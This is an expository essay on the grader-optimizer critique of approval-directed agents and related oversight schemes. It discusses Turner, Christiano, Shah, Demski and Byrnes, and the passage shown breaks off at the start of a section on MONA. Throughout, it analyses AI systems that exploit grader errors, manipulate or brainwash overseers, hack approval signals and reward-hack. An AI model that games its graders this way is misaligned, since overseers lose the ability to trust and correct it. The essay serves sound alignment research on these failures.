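# The grader-optimizer critique of approval-directed agents, iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling

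## What the critique says and how to test it on a scheme

The grader-optimizer critique is an argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. It concerns systems in which an actor produces plans, actions or answers and a grader scores them. The claim is that an actor whose main goal is a high score will search for ways to fool the grader, and that a capable enough actor will succeed. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, set this out in two 2022 essays, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (whose citation also credits Garrett Baker) and *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. He concluded that researchers should give up several well-known proposals for supervising advanced AI.

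These proposals exist because people will have to oversee AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. An approval-directed agent takes the action its overseer would rate highest on reflection. Iterated amplification gives the overseer AI helpers and then trains a faster model on the result. In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants help people judge the next, harder task. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Each proposal includes something that assigns scores, and the critique's implications for it depend on how those scores affect the AI that receives them.

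### Actors, graders and the two halves of alignment

Much of present AI training already uses a grader. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical score called a reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) explains that the basic version strengthens each action in proportion to the rewards that follow it, with more distant rewards counting for less. People cannot score millions of outputs by hand, so developers often collect a sample of human judgments, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward.

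Turner's example is an AI that should make an enormous number of diamonds. The designers build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan leads to, and they train an actor to propose plans that the grader rates highly. Outer alignment then means finding a sufficiently good grader, and inner alignment means getting the actor to pursue the grader's ratings.

Suppose inner alignment succeeds completely, so that the actor's decisions aim only at high ratings. The grader, like any real grader, makes mistakes, and it rates some plans much higher than they deserve. The designers would consider such a plan a failure, but the actor would choose it for its high rating. An actor that searches widely and understands how the grader works will therefore find the plans that the grader overrates most, which Turner calls adversarial inputs. The designers have aligned the actor to evaluations of diamonds,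 so they have no good reason to expect diamonds. Better inner alignment makes this problem worse, as does greater capability, because both lead the actor to exploit the grader's errors more.

Turner thinks that filing this under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, hides something. He imagines two people, one fanatical about pink diamonds and the other about white diamonds. If both became superintelligent, both would still make diamonds, even though their goals differ. He thinks an AI that cares about evaluations of diamonds would not, because an evaluation is a different kind of thing from a diamond, however similar the early behavior is. The second essay relies heavily on this intuition about two imagined cases.

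Turner also doesn't think simple goals help. A superintelligent actor would exploit a grader for planting flowers or moving a single strawberry much as it would exploit a grader for human values. He takes this as a sign that the difficulty comes from the arrangement, not the goal. An actor can't fool a grader that gives one point to a single plan written out in advance and zero to every other plan, an exception Turner accepted when a correspondent raised it. His narrower claim covers graders that must recognize good plans the designers could not have specified themselves. This is the case that matters, because such plans are the reason to want a very capable AI.

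### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner's main illustration is a mother whose child has been goofing off at school. He gives her two unrealistic options. She can produce "evaluation-child", who cares intensely about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well.

Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother. Each day he imagines her rating his possible plans for hard work and for good behavior, and he picks the plan with the highest total. While he is young, that plan is usually to work hard. Then he learns that she has a crush on the gym teacher, and his model of her rates plans a little higher when they involve time near the gym, so he studies slightly less and spends slightly more time there. As he grows much smarter, he works out how her evaluation operates and discovers that some strange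 input (Turner imagines runes on an unused blackboard and a head tilted at 63 degrees) makes the model return ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He has no reason to reject that input, because a high rating is what he wanted.

Value-child, offered the same blackboard plan, predicts that it involves no hard work and drops it. In a story in the second essay, he arrives at school and finds his friends talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will distract him in mathematics, so he makes an excuse to walk off with a classmate and discuss a homework problem. He does evaluate his options, but his goal is the hard work, and a high evaluation is only a by-product of finding a way to do it.

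Value-child can still make mistakes. A reader suggested to Turner that value-child might pick up some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and let a friend operate. Turner agreed that he could make such a mistake, but maintained that value-child stumbles into errors and would rather avoid them, while evaluation-child looks for them. He also argues that designers should not build a computation that works against them and then a second one to restrain it, just as nobody puts a small refrigerator into a toaster to cool the toast.

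### What the claim leaves out

Several readers misunderstood the first essay, which prompted the second. Both contain clarifications that matter more than the parable for judging real schemes.

The critique concerns what the trained agent wants, not whether it was graded during training. Suppose developers give an agent a reward of +1 whenever it touches a diamond. The rewards change how the agent thinks, and its thinking may come to center on diamonds, on touching shiny things, or on reward. Turner holds that such training does not necessarily produce an agent that aims at reward, and he says he was never criticizing the use of a grader to instill real care about diamonds. Redwood Research makes a similar distinction. An AI may have learned by rote to hard-code the answers to faulty test cases because this earned reward, or it may choose its actions because they lead to reward. The two can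 look the same in training, so knowing that developers trained a model on a grader's scores does not settle whether the model wants high scores.

Fooling the grader also doesn't require tampering with its hardware, because the grading rule itself can give a plan the wrong score. Securing the machine that runs the rule therefore gives no protection against such plans. The grader doesn't even need to be a physical object. An actor could optimize for how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan if he thought about it for a while, even though Einstein is dead.

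An agent may also use a grader without being a grader-optimizer. Turner gives the example of thinking of five things to do with his brother and choosing whichever sounds most fun. He would be a grader-optimizer only if his one goal in life were to find and carry out the plan that he would rate as most fun. In a later edit, he clarified that the term applies when the grader's output is the main or only thing that the actor optimizes. A quiz at the end of the second essay describes two scenes with a man named Bill. Bill is not a grader-optimizer in the scene where he finds his workshop burgled and quickly weighs options for getting his diamonds back. He is one in the scene where he lies on his bed and studies neuroscience to convince himself that he has diamonds.

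### The optimizer's curse in numbers

Turner presents the danger as an extreme form of the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analyzed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are correct on average, because the highest estimate in a batch is probably one that came out too high.

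The cleanest example makes every plan equally good, with a true value of zero, and gives each score an independent error from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winning score then consists entirely of error. With n plans its expected size is

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the bell curve, Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x, and the integral runs over all x. For 3 plans this comes to 0.85 and for 10 plans to 1.54, according to the original figures as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces them. For 100 plans, Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, puts the expected distance between the highest and lowest draw at 5.015. Because the bell curve is symmetric, that distance is twice the expected maximum, as Cook notes elsewhere, so the winner's expected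 error is about 2.5. Grossmann (2022), in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, computes 3.24 for 1,000. In other words, a search through a thousand equally good plans returns one that the grader overrates by more than three times the size of a typical mistake.

The worst case is when all the plans are equally good, because their scores then differ only through error. Smith and Winkler reported in a 2007 correction that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, though more slowly than a faulty simulation in their original paper had indicated. Errors shared by all the options also do less harm, because they don't change the ranking.

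The top-scored plan can also be much better than a random plan even though it falls short of its score. Suppose that the true quality of plans varies as much as the grader's errors do, again along a bell curve. Then half of the winner's lead is real. The top-scored plan of 1,000 beats the average by about 4.6 units on the grader's scale and by about 2.3 units in true quality. The winner's error also grows slowly as the number of plans increases. On Cook's approximation for large samples, the winner among a million equally good plans has an error of slightly under 5 units. If all grading errors behaved like this, wide search would be only a minor problem.

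Whether optimizing a flawed reward produces useful policies may depend on how the reward's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes reinforcement learning from human feedback with the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If the errors have light tails, meaning that huge errors are vanishingly rare, then relaxing the penalty allows the true value of the best policies to rise without limit. With heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the starting model. The paper reports that errors in actual reward models were consistent with light tails, but warns that future sources of reward may differ.

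Present-day systems show the ordinary strength of the curse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds. Each round produced four candidates, and the best one was kept if it beat the current version on a small test set. The final score on that test set exceeded accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. A better grader removed most of the gap. No part of the procedure was designed to deceive. The gap came from noise, which a larger test averages out, and from reusing the same items. Averaging helps much less when an actor has found a systematic blind spot and built its plan to exploit it.

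Turner has that last situation in mind, and it is worse than the bell-curve example suggests because evaluation-child does not draw his plans at random. Smith and Winkler proposed treating high estimates with skepticism, using Bayesian methods to pull them back toward what one expected beforehand. Turner replies that this requires a correct prior and a correct idea of how large the errors are, and that a search over a very wide space would find plans that exploit mistakes in those too. He grants that the curse comes in degrees. A researcher who compares three projects, and happens to be grumpy while considering the best of them, may choose badly, but the mistake is survivable.

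### The schemes Turner would give up

The second essay asks researchers to abandon all schemes that motivate an agent to get high outputs from a grader. Turner names these:

- Approval-directed agents, if they choose from a rich set of actions. He thinks that three paragraphs of English already leave room for seriously adversarial actions. With a small set of possible actions he expects the problem to be fairly tame.
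- Approval-based amplification, if the designers intend the trained agent to want the amplified overseer's ratings for their own sake.
- Indirect normativity, which means specifying an AI's goal by pointing to an idealized judge or process, in any form where the AI optimizes that judge's evaluations. One version would consult a simulated civilization that has worked out what humanity would want.
- An AI that aims to have a "direct reporter" announce that the diamond is in the room. A direct reporter is a component that truthfully reports what a model knows, which researchers on eliciting latent knowledge hope to train.

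The first essay has a shorter list: an AI motivated to optimize human approval, an AI motivated to find plans that an excellent reward model rates highly, and any other approach that treats human judgment as a black-box function and aims the AI at maximizing it.

Neither list mentions debate or recursive reward modeling. The general wording could cover them, but only where the designers want an agent that pursues the judge's verdict or the reward model's score, and Turner doubted that debate or amplification would produce such an agent. His conditions on amplification and on the size of the action space also make the list an argument against certain intended motivations, some of which share the names of well-known schemes.

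Turner is still about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against actors of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates, based on an argument rather than a calculation. The argument concerns a popular proposal to strengthen the grader as the actor improves, so that the grader always stays ahead. People usually defend this proposal by saying that judging a plan is easier than coming up with one. Turner answers that this advantage disappears when the actor knows how the grader judges and designs its plan to compromise that judgment. He suspects that a human grader could not withstand even a human actor with this single aim. Amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate are all ways of strengthening a grader, so if he is right, their main benefit fails exactly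 when the actor aims for a high score.

### Shah's three conditions

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at DeepMind, argued with Turner at length in the comments under the essays. He took the practical upshot to be that researchers should prefer agents like value-child to approval-directed agents, amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, and he pointed out that the case for this has two steps. Grader-optimizers are dangerous because of some problem, and the agents that come out of these schemes are grader-optimizers. The word has to mean the same thing in both steps. Shah therefore asked for a definition that would

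1. include the systems that approval-directed agents, iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling would plausibly produce,
2. exclude Turner's preferred design, the value-executor, an agent that cares about the thing itself, and
3. imply a high probability of disaster in a way that does not apply equally to value-executors.

A definition of "grader-optimizer" can easily meet one of these conditions and fail another. If a grader-optimizer is any agent that selects plans by a score, the definition includes the schemes, but it also includes Turner's own pseudocode for a value-executor, which keeps changes to a plan when an internal evaluation favors them. If a grader-optimizer is instead an agent that thinks about the grader and how to fool it, someone has to show that debate or amplification would produce one. Even this definition doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of agent,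 because a careful value-executor would also think about how its own judgment might go wrong, in order to protect it.

Shah most strongly challenged the comparison in the third condition. He imagined an "almost-value-child", whose mother meant to instill hard work but instead instilled a love of challenges that require hard work. That child enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. A capable agent pursuing a flawed value does damage, much as one optimizing for a flawed grader does, so showing that imperfect graders are dangerous doesn't settle which design to choose. Turner answered that imperfections in values matter far less than imperfections in graders, because no part of the agent searches for situations where its values fail. Shah disagreed because he thought a wrong value would itself direct the agent's optimization.

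In Turner's best attempt at a definition, a grader-optimizer makes its decisions mainly on the basis of some evaluative component's output and steers toward making that output as high as possible. It plans around the grader's output, whereas a value-executor uses the grader only to favor or reject a plan. Turner did not think this or his other attempts sufficed, and he said he had relied on examples because he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction he wanted to draw.

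Despite the admission, the critique still applies in clear cases. Evaluation-child is a grader-optimizer on any reading, and so is an AI deliberately built to find the plan with the highest rating. But Turner can no longer judge a scheme by its name alone.

The later paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a usable definition. It calls a model reward-seeking if the model represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. To test for this, the experimenters train two copies of one model on synthetic documents that describe opposite grader preferences, while some other authority, such as the user, wants the reverse of whatever the grader wants. They then measure how far the behavior of the two copies diverges. Evaluation-child would change course if he came to believe that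 his mother rewarded something else, while value-child would carry on working, so the measure separates them as Shah's second condition requires. It also makes the first condition checkable on a trained model. It does not satisfy the third, because a model can be sensitive to its grader without being set on a disaster. The definition is also broader than Turner's, since it does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval as a means to something else.

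### Questions to put to a scheme

Without an agreed definition, the sensible course is to take each scheme apart and ask about the features that drive the argument.

Schemes differ in what the grader scores, which may be a plan that unfolds over years, one action, or the answer to a question. A long plan offers more ways to fool the grader than a choice among ten buttons does. Schemes also differ in whether the grader sees only the finished plan or also the reasoning behind it.

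One way to test a scheme is to identify who gains from a wrong score. In the parable, only the child gains, and nobody else in the house has a reason to point out the error. A scheme can change this by rewarding another system for exposing the error. It can also make the problem worse if the grader relies on assistants that gain from the same error.

One way to test a scheme is to look at how many options it searches and where they come from. In the bell-curve example, going from 10 random plans to 1,000 roughly doubles the winning plan's expected error. A handful of plans from an actor that has studied the grader could be more dangerous than either random set.

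One question to ask about a scheme is whether the trained agent wants the score. If it does, the critique applies fully, and the answers to the other questions determine how much harm follows. If it does not, a faulty grader can still do damage by training the agent to care about the wrong thing. For example, developers who mistakenly reward an agent for holding a picture of diamonds in front of the camera may end up with an agent that cares about pictures of diamonds and keeps making them, whatever anyone thinks of them.

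## Approval-directed agents

The approval-directed agent comes closest of the schemes Turner would give up to his description of a grader-optimizer, because it takes whichever action gets the highest rating. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the design in *Approval directed agents* (December 2014) as an alternative to AI systems that pursue goals. In later essays he raised much the same objection as Turner and gave several answers to it.

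### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano describes the design with two characters, a human overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available option if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything at the time, because Arthur predicts his ratings.

A goal-directed chess program plays whatever wins, including moves that Hugh would never understand, whereas Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would judge good after long thought. A move therefore has to look good to both of them, and Christiano accepted that every decision can only be as good as the weaker of the two allows. He hoped to raise this limit by starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthening both together, which is the idea behind iterated amplification.

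Hugh's ratings have to convey more than which action is best. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by giving a much lower rating, such as −1,000, to driving onto a bridge that will collapse. The expected rating of driving then falls to about −9, and Arthur takes the detour.

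Christiano expected mistakes in this design to do less harm than mistakes in a goal. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem and resist correction, because correction would keep it from achieving that goal. By contrast, if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur acts half-heartedly, and people notice and fix the problem. *Act based agents* describes a very wide range of good-enough interpretations of human wishes around the right one. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they would disapprove of an AI killing its user. An agent that starts with any of these good-enough interpretations will ask the user what to do and refrain from manipulation, which gives the user a chance to correct its remaining mistakes.

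### Why Hugh rates actions and not outcomes

To rate an outcome, Hugh would have to judge a whole possible future, which might last billions of years and be as alien to him as our world would be to the first farmers. Christiano argues in *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year after the first essay, that nobody could do this well without becoming radically wiser and settling what kind of society we want.

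To rate an AI's actions, Hugh has to know everything the AI knows, but nothing more. Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh could find out which one if he investigated for long enough, but he only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the AI knows and how long it has to think. If Hugh thinks at least that long and uses at least that much evidence, an AI that predicts Hugh's opinion will pick the same box as an AI that predicts where the diamond is.

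This is still a demanding condition, and it becomes harder to meet as Arthur improves. If Arthur has noticed that one of the boxes holds a convincing fake and Hugh has no way of learning this, the two predictions differ and Arthur goes with Hugh's opinion. Christiano says users must be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems, though they may spend days on a decision the AI makes in seconds and may use other AI systems to help.

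Rating actions also changes how Arthur treats the future. An agent that wants an outcome chooses today's action partly for what it makes possible later, and controlling its own ratings would make a lot possible. Arthur chooses each action for the rating that action will get, so planning to seize the rating system next year doesn't help unless Hugh approves of the plan. Training that rewards each step only by the overseer's approval of that step is one attempt to make a real system similarly indifferent to future control over its ratings.

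### A search over inputs to Hugh's judgment

Arthur's rule can be written as

a* = argmax E[R(a)], over all actions a in A,

where A is the set of available actions, R(a) is the rating Hugh would give to action a after reflection, and E is Arthur's expectation. Good consequences affect the choice only through Hugh's opinion of them. Letting Hugh reflect for longer replaces R with a better function, but the better function will still have errors somewhere. If A is large and Arthur is good at finding the maximum, a* will probably be an action that Hugh badly overrates.

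The design looks more robust with an apathetic Hugh than it does under Turner's argument, because this Hugh's errors are mild and give Arthur little to exploit. Turner's argument depends on rare, very large errors, which even an otherwise careful overseer can make. If Arthur always takes the top-rated action, it will select such an error whenever it can find one.

Christiano presents the case against his own position in *In defense of maximization*. People ultimately care about good consequences and use their approval of an AI's actions only as a stand-in, and the two are especially likely to diverge at the extremes. Hugh might misunderstand the top-rated action and think its consequences impossibly good. The action might come with an argument that exploits human weaknesses, or merely viewing it might compromise his computer and hand over control of the approval signal. Christiano concedes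 that an approval-maximizer seeks out such actions.

A commenter on the 2014 essay illustrated the objection with an example. Suppose Arthur has a computer of unlimited power and an atom-by-atom scan of Hugh. For every action it could take, Arthur runs a copy of Hugh in a box, gives the copy a detailed description of the action and a dial to indicate approval, and then takes the action with the highest approval. The commenter thought this procedure would of course find a sequence of actions that brainwashes Hugh into approving.

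Christiano replied that Arthur would find such a sequence only if he searched over sequences and Hugh rated each one as a whole. A search over individual actions finds ones that lead Hugh to approve. Suppose brainwashing Hugh takes a hundred messages, each preparing him for the next. An agent that chooses one message at a time has no reason to begin, because the first message would have to earn the top rating by itself. Christiano added that the bad effect occurs when Hugh reads the description of the actions, not when Arthur carries them out.

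The point about descriptions is only partly reassuring. It suggests that the winning action won't be a plot, since Arthur picked it for its effect on a simulated reader and nothing in that process favors harm in the outside world. But the process doesn't favor useful actions either, and Turner's diamond example depends only on that. Practical versions of the scheme also show some descriptions to a real person. In the version that Christiano defends, Arthur takes most actions without human involvement, the overseer reviews a small fraction beforehand, and Arthur chooses every action to do as well as possible if the overseer reviews it. Christiano acknowledges in *Abstract approval-direction* that Arthur will then optimize its actions so that merely viewing them distorts the human's judgment, and that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

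Christiano defends approval-directed agents by arguing that rating actions leaves only deliberate misunderstandings and attacks on the overseer to worry about. He thinks these are much easier to handle than every way an outcome could go wrong. The overseer can also get help from AI systems as capable as the agent, for example by moderating an argument between two agents with rival proposals, and can have slightly weaker systems look for holes in the rating process beforehand. These measures strengthen the grader, but Turner doubts that strengthening the grader can be enough. Christiano gave up on a related safeguard, in which a slightly less intelligent filter checked each output before the operator saw it, because the smarter systems might implicitly communicate with the filter.

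### How much room a single action leaves

Christiano's reply about sequences works only if single actions are small. An agent with ten buttons that plans a hundred presses ahead has 10¹⁰⁰ plans to choose from. If it chooses one press at a time, it compares ten options a hundred times, or 1,000 in all. This difference is why Turner makes an exception for small sets of actions, although he has other objections to the approach.

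One of Christiano's examples fits the exception. He had written a function to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization. He noted that he could instead have labeled some cases with the method to use and trained a model to predict his labels. His labels might be wrong, but neither method could brainwash him.

Turner worries about actions that consist of three paragraphs of English. If each action is a 300-word text drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10⁹⁰⁰ possible actions, far more than the number of hundred-press plans. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the argument requires only that a few would exploit Hugh and that the agent is clever enough to compose one. A text can also set out an entire plan, so rating it as one action brings back the search over sequences that Christiano meant to avoid. Turner doesn't quantify how rich the set of actions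 must be for the problem to arise, but an AI that writes emails or computer code falls outside his exception.

Issa Rice, in *Possibility of act-based agents*, noticed the same weak point while collecting doubts about the proposal and Christiano's answers to them. Christiano's answer about sequences depends on what counts as an atomic action, and he sometimes describes something as large as "help me stay in control" as one. In *Act based agents*, he lists preferences a person could have about a chess move: that castling looks best, that the bishop should survive, that the game should end in a win, and that the win should bring the research team respect. He acknowledges that he does not know where in this range the robustness disappears.

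A designer could try to split a complex action into small ones. Christiano suggested that if a system sends a string of bits to a motor, each bit could count as an action. An AI could also write a paragraph this way, choosing between only two options at a time. But small actions are harder for Hugh to judge. Another reader objected that people don't approve of bare movements. "I want to move my foot over here" means little to Hugh, even if it is the first step of walking over to release a nanovirus. He has to judge a tiny action by where it will probably lead, which means forecasting Arthur's later choices. Christiano agreed that Hugh must reason about how well actions serve his goals.

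Even so, small actions help considerably. An agent that chooses a whole paragraph from 10⁹⁰⁰ texts can land on a manipulative one because it confuses Hugh the most, but an agent that writes bit by bit would produce that paragraph only if Hugh favored every step toward it. A design called a quantilizer weakens the search in another way, by keeping the rich actions but choosing at random among the better-rated ones.

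### Approval for each step of thought

Christiano's other answer is to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. If Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings using any computation that helps it find a highly rated action, it may end up studying Hugh's blind spots. Under Christiano's proposal, Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would rate that calculation highly as a next step. Hugh would not approve of the step "look for descriptions that confuse Hugh", so Arthur would not take it. Hugh's ratings would still contain as many errors, but Arthur would not be looking for them.

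In the original essay, Christiano says that an internally approval-directed agent may be better for Hugh than one that maximizes his approval. The maximizer might find and take actions that Hugh rates highly because he doesn't understand them. The internally approval-directed agent cares how the approval comes about, and in this respect it resembles Turner's value-child.

*Abstract approval-direction* gives two standards for the internal decisions. The first is that every internal decision should raise V(a), the overseer's rating of the final action a. This is ordinary maximization spread across more components, because a component that discovers Hugh's blind spots would raise V(a) very effectively. The second gives each internal decision i its own rating function Vᵢ, which ranks the options for that decision. Christiano preferred the second standard to the extent designers can implement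 it, though he didn't think the first was really problematic either.

A skeptical commenter couldn't see how this would avoid errors in Hugh's ratings "rather than moving them one level down". The complaint is partly right. Arthur still takes the step with the highest predicted rating, so every Vᵢ is a grader with its own errors. The danger again depends on how many options Arthur has at each step. If he is choosing between checking a box again, comparing the weights of the two boxes and stopping, Turner's exception for small action spaces applies, and a long series of such choices might replace one dangerous search. But if a step can be "consider the following three paragraphs", choosing the step involves the same dangerous search, now as part of Arthur's deliberation.

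Arthur also can't base every internal decision on Hugh's approval. For example, it can't ask whether Hugh would approve of moving data from one register to another, because working out the answer requires moving data between registers. At some depth it must run routines that somebody wrote or that training produced. Christiano thought this causes trouble only if a goal-directed level lies beneath the lowest approval-directed one. In *In defense of maximization*, he hopes that the lowest-level routines will be weaker than the overseer, so that the same problem is smaller and more familiar there.

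A programmer who assembles Arthur from understood parts could perhaps arrange this. It is much harder with a neural network trained on the quality of its outputs, because training adjusts everything inside the network according to its effect on the final result. Christiano recognized that such methods in some sense inherently optimize external behavior, and he asked whether user feedback could be applied to the internal processes instead. He told one commenter that his largest concern about the scheme was whether approval-directed behavior at the low level would add up to approval-directed behavior at the high level.

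In his reply to the brainwashing scenario, Christiano wrote that internal approval is not really relevant for "prosaic AGI", meaning very capable AI built with broadly the same methods as today's. He also conceded that even if a dumb process generates the options, a long enough search will turn up actions that Hugh judges poorly, and said that ideally Hugh should be smarter than whatever generates the options. Internal approval-direction is the only one of his answers that changes what Arthur looks for, and so the only one that directly addresses Turner's objection, but Christiano did not expect it to matter much for the kind of system people are building.

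### Turner's change of mind

Turner used to find approval-direction attractive. In *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (2019), his review of a book by AI researcher Stuart Russell, he discussed Russell's proposal that an AI should be uncertain about human preferences and learn them from what people do. He worried that this required getting one component after another right, and he offered Arthur and Hugh as an example of a more robust design. He wrote that Arthur does what a predictor recommends at each step, which is different from maximizing a signal, and that errors in prediction "almost certainly" don't produce behavior adversarial to human interests.

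He also wrote the comments under the review that defend approval-based methods, since he quotes the review in them as his own. He called it critical that nobody selects the agent's policy to maximize a signal, and said this was part of why the methods intrigued him. He argued that only a very specific kind of agent pursues money or control as a means to its ends, and that maximization reliably produces such agents while little else does. He held these opinions lightly because he had only started to read Christiano's work. Three years later he asked researchers to give up on approval-directed agents with rich action spaces.

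The two positions overlap more than the reversal suggests. In 2019 Turner was considering an agent's behavior over time, and an agent that never plans for later ratings has less use for power. His 2022 argument concerns the search an agent performs when making a single choice. Arthur could have no long-term ambitions and still always pick the paragraph that best fools Hugh. Turner can therefore no longer claim, at least for rich actions, that errors in predicted approval almost never turn adversarial. He later added a note to the review disowning its treatment of reward functions as specifying goals, but the note doesn't mention approval-direction.

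In 2019, one reader pointed out that Arthur must correctly learn what "considered it at length" means and needs a model of the present Hugh from which the reflection can start, so it wasn't obvious that the design was much more robust than Russell's. Turner answered that the advantage was in how the design fails, since a worse predictor of approval should lead to worse performance rather than disaster. Another reader observed that every good property of the agent depends on the overseer approving of it. If the overseer would disapprove of the AI learning that God isn't real, the AI has an incentive to conceal the discovery or act as if it had never made it. An overseer with ordinary human preferences about what to hear is enough to cause this failure, even without a brilliant search or a strange input.

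### The present Hugh and the future Hugh

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) gives a different reason to think that approval-direction does more than relabel the problem. It starts with wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. If a box computes the agent's reward, and the agent predicts the box's output and plans to make it high, the agent has an incentive to rewire the box. Designers can remove this incentive by having the agent evaluate plans with the function that is in the box now. If that function rewards diamonds, it gives a low score to a future with a rewired box and no diamonds. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading.

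In the hard problem, the judge is a person, Hugh. If an AI plans to make Hugh's future evaluation high, its best plan may be to deceive or brainwash him. Approval-direction copies the solution to the easy problem by having the present Hugh judge what Arthur is about to do. The present Hugh is appalled by the idea of being brainwashed, and his judgment is used even if he would approve of the plan afterward.

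Christiano worked through a small example in an exchange with a commenter. Arthur can do nothing or hack Hugh, and its rating may come from the unhacked Hugh or a hacked Hugh. A short-sighted reward-maximizer hacks if the hacked Hugh would rate hacking higher than the unhacked Hugh would rate doing nothing. Arthur instead treats the probability p that Hugh has been hacked as the same whichever option it chooses. Suppose the unhacked Hugh gives 1 to doing nothing and 0 to hacking, and the hacked Hugh does the reverse. Then doing nothing has an expected rating of 1 − p and hacking has p, so Arthur hacks only if p is above one half.

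The remaining problem is that p depends on what Arthur expects itself to do, so a belief that it will hack Hugh can be self-fulfilling. Christiano acknowledged this and proposed two protections. The first is to keep the set of actions small enough that an attack in one step is unlikely. The second is to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen, which sets p to zero, at least for this action.

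This is a good answer to tampering because it removes Arthur's reason to change Hugh. But it doesn't correct the errors Hugh already makes, and a description that confuses the present Hugh will still get a high rating from him. Turner's objection would apply even if the easy problem were solved, because he also warns against fixing a utility function and searching all possible plans for the one it scores highest.

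Demski presented approval-direction as an unfinished solution. He asked how anyone could trust the learned model of human evaluation, and how a system that judges actions one by one could compete with systems that plan ahead.

### Pride as a working example

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, took up Demski's parallel in March 2026. Byrnes doesn't believe that iterated amplification can produce very powerful AI, and he wanted to separate the idea of approval-directed agents from that method. He argued that people already have something like an approval-directed agent in their sense of pride.

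Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who is proud of being honest. Behind this pride is at least one person, again called Hugh, whom Alex greatly admires and who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But as soon as Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he drops it. Byrnes attributes this to "Approval Reward", a hypothesized innate drive in the brain's reward system that gives Alex a small burst of pleasure when he thinks of himself as honest.

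Byrnes distinguishes this motive from planning to win approval or status in the future. People sometimes act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that those they care about most will despise them for it. The person they admire may be long dead, or a cartoon character. Byrnes only needs a few people to behave this way sometimes, because this shows that a capable general intelligence can have such a motive and gives him an example to study.

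The example supports Demski's point about tampering better than it answers Turner. Alex and evaluation-child both consult a model of someone else's judgment before acting, so the difference must be in how they use the verdict. Evaluation-child searches for the highest rating, while Alex, as Byrnes describes him, drops the plans that shame him. A person who worked hard at feeling honest could presumably find flattering descriptions of his lies that the imagined Hugh would accept. Alex's pride shows that an internal judge can protect the real Hugh from manipulation, but not that the judge would withstand a determined search by the mind that contains it.

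Byrnes acknowledged that he had no plan for building such an AI, and he restated Demski's two worries as problems he had not solved. One is that a real human can't inspect the AI's plans. A person considers several plans per second in daily life, or millions a year. Useful AI labor would probably require billions or trillions of evaluations, and the plans would be expressed in concepts that no human can read. The AI therefore needs a learned stand-in for the human, which may diverge from the original. Alex has a smaller version of the same problem, since his pride depends on what he believes Hugh values, even if he is wrong. A reader asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good, since no feedback seems to reach it. Byrnes replied that he was offering a case study, not a method.

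The second problem is competence. Suppose an AI that is inventing nanotechnology must decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. A faithful imitation of today's supervisor can't evaluate the idea, because the supervisor doesn't know what the words mean. Designers could let the imitation learn more physics than the supervisor knows, but it would then give verdicts that the supervisor has never given and could not check. An unnoticed divergence from the supervisor's judgment would do the most damage in these cases.

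## Myopic training with approval

Christiano's Arthur gains nothing from preparing for later ratings. Reinforcement learning usually encourages such preparation, because it credits an early action with rewards that arrive much later. Farquhar, Varma, senior author Rohin Shah and their colleagues at Google DeepMind removed that credit from training in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

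Reward hacking is behavior that raises the reward without doing the intended task. Developers usually deal with it by noticing it and changing the reward, which doesn't work if nobody notices. MONA is meant to stop an agent from learning exploits that take several steps, including those the overseer cannot recognize.

### The two objectives

In a state sₜ, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action aₜ that maximizes

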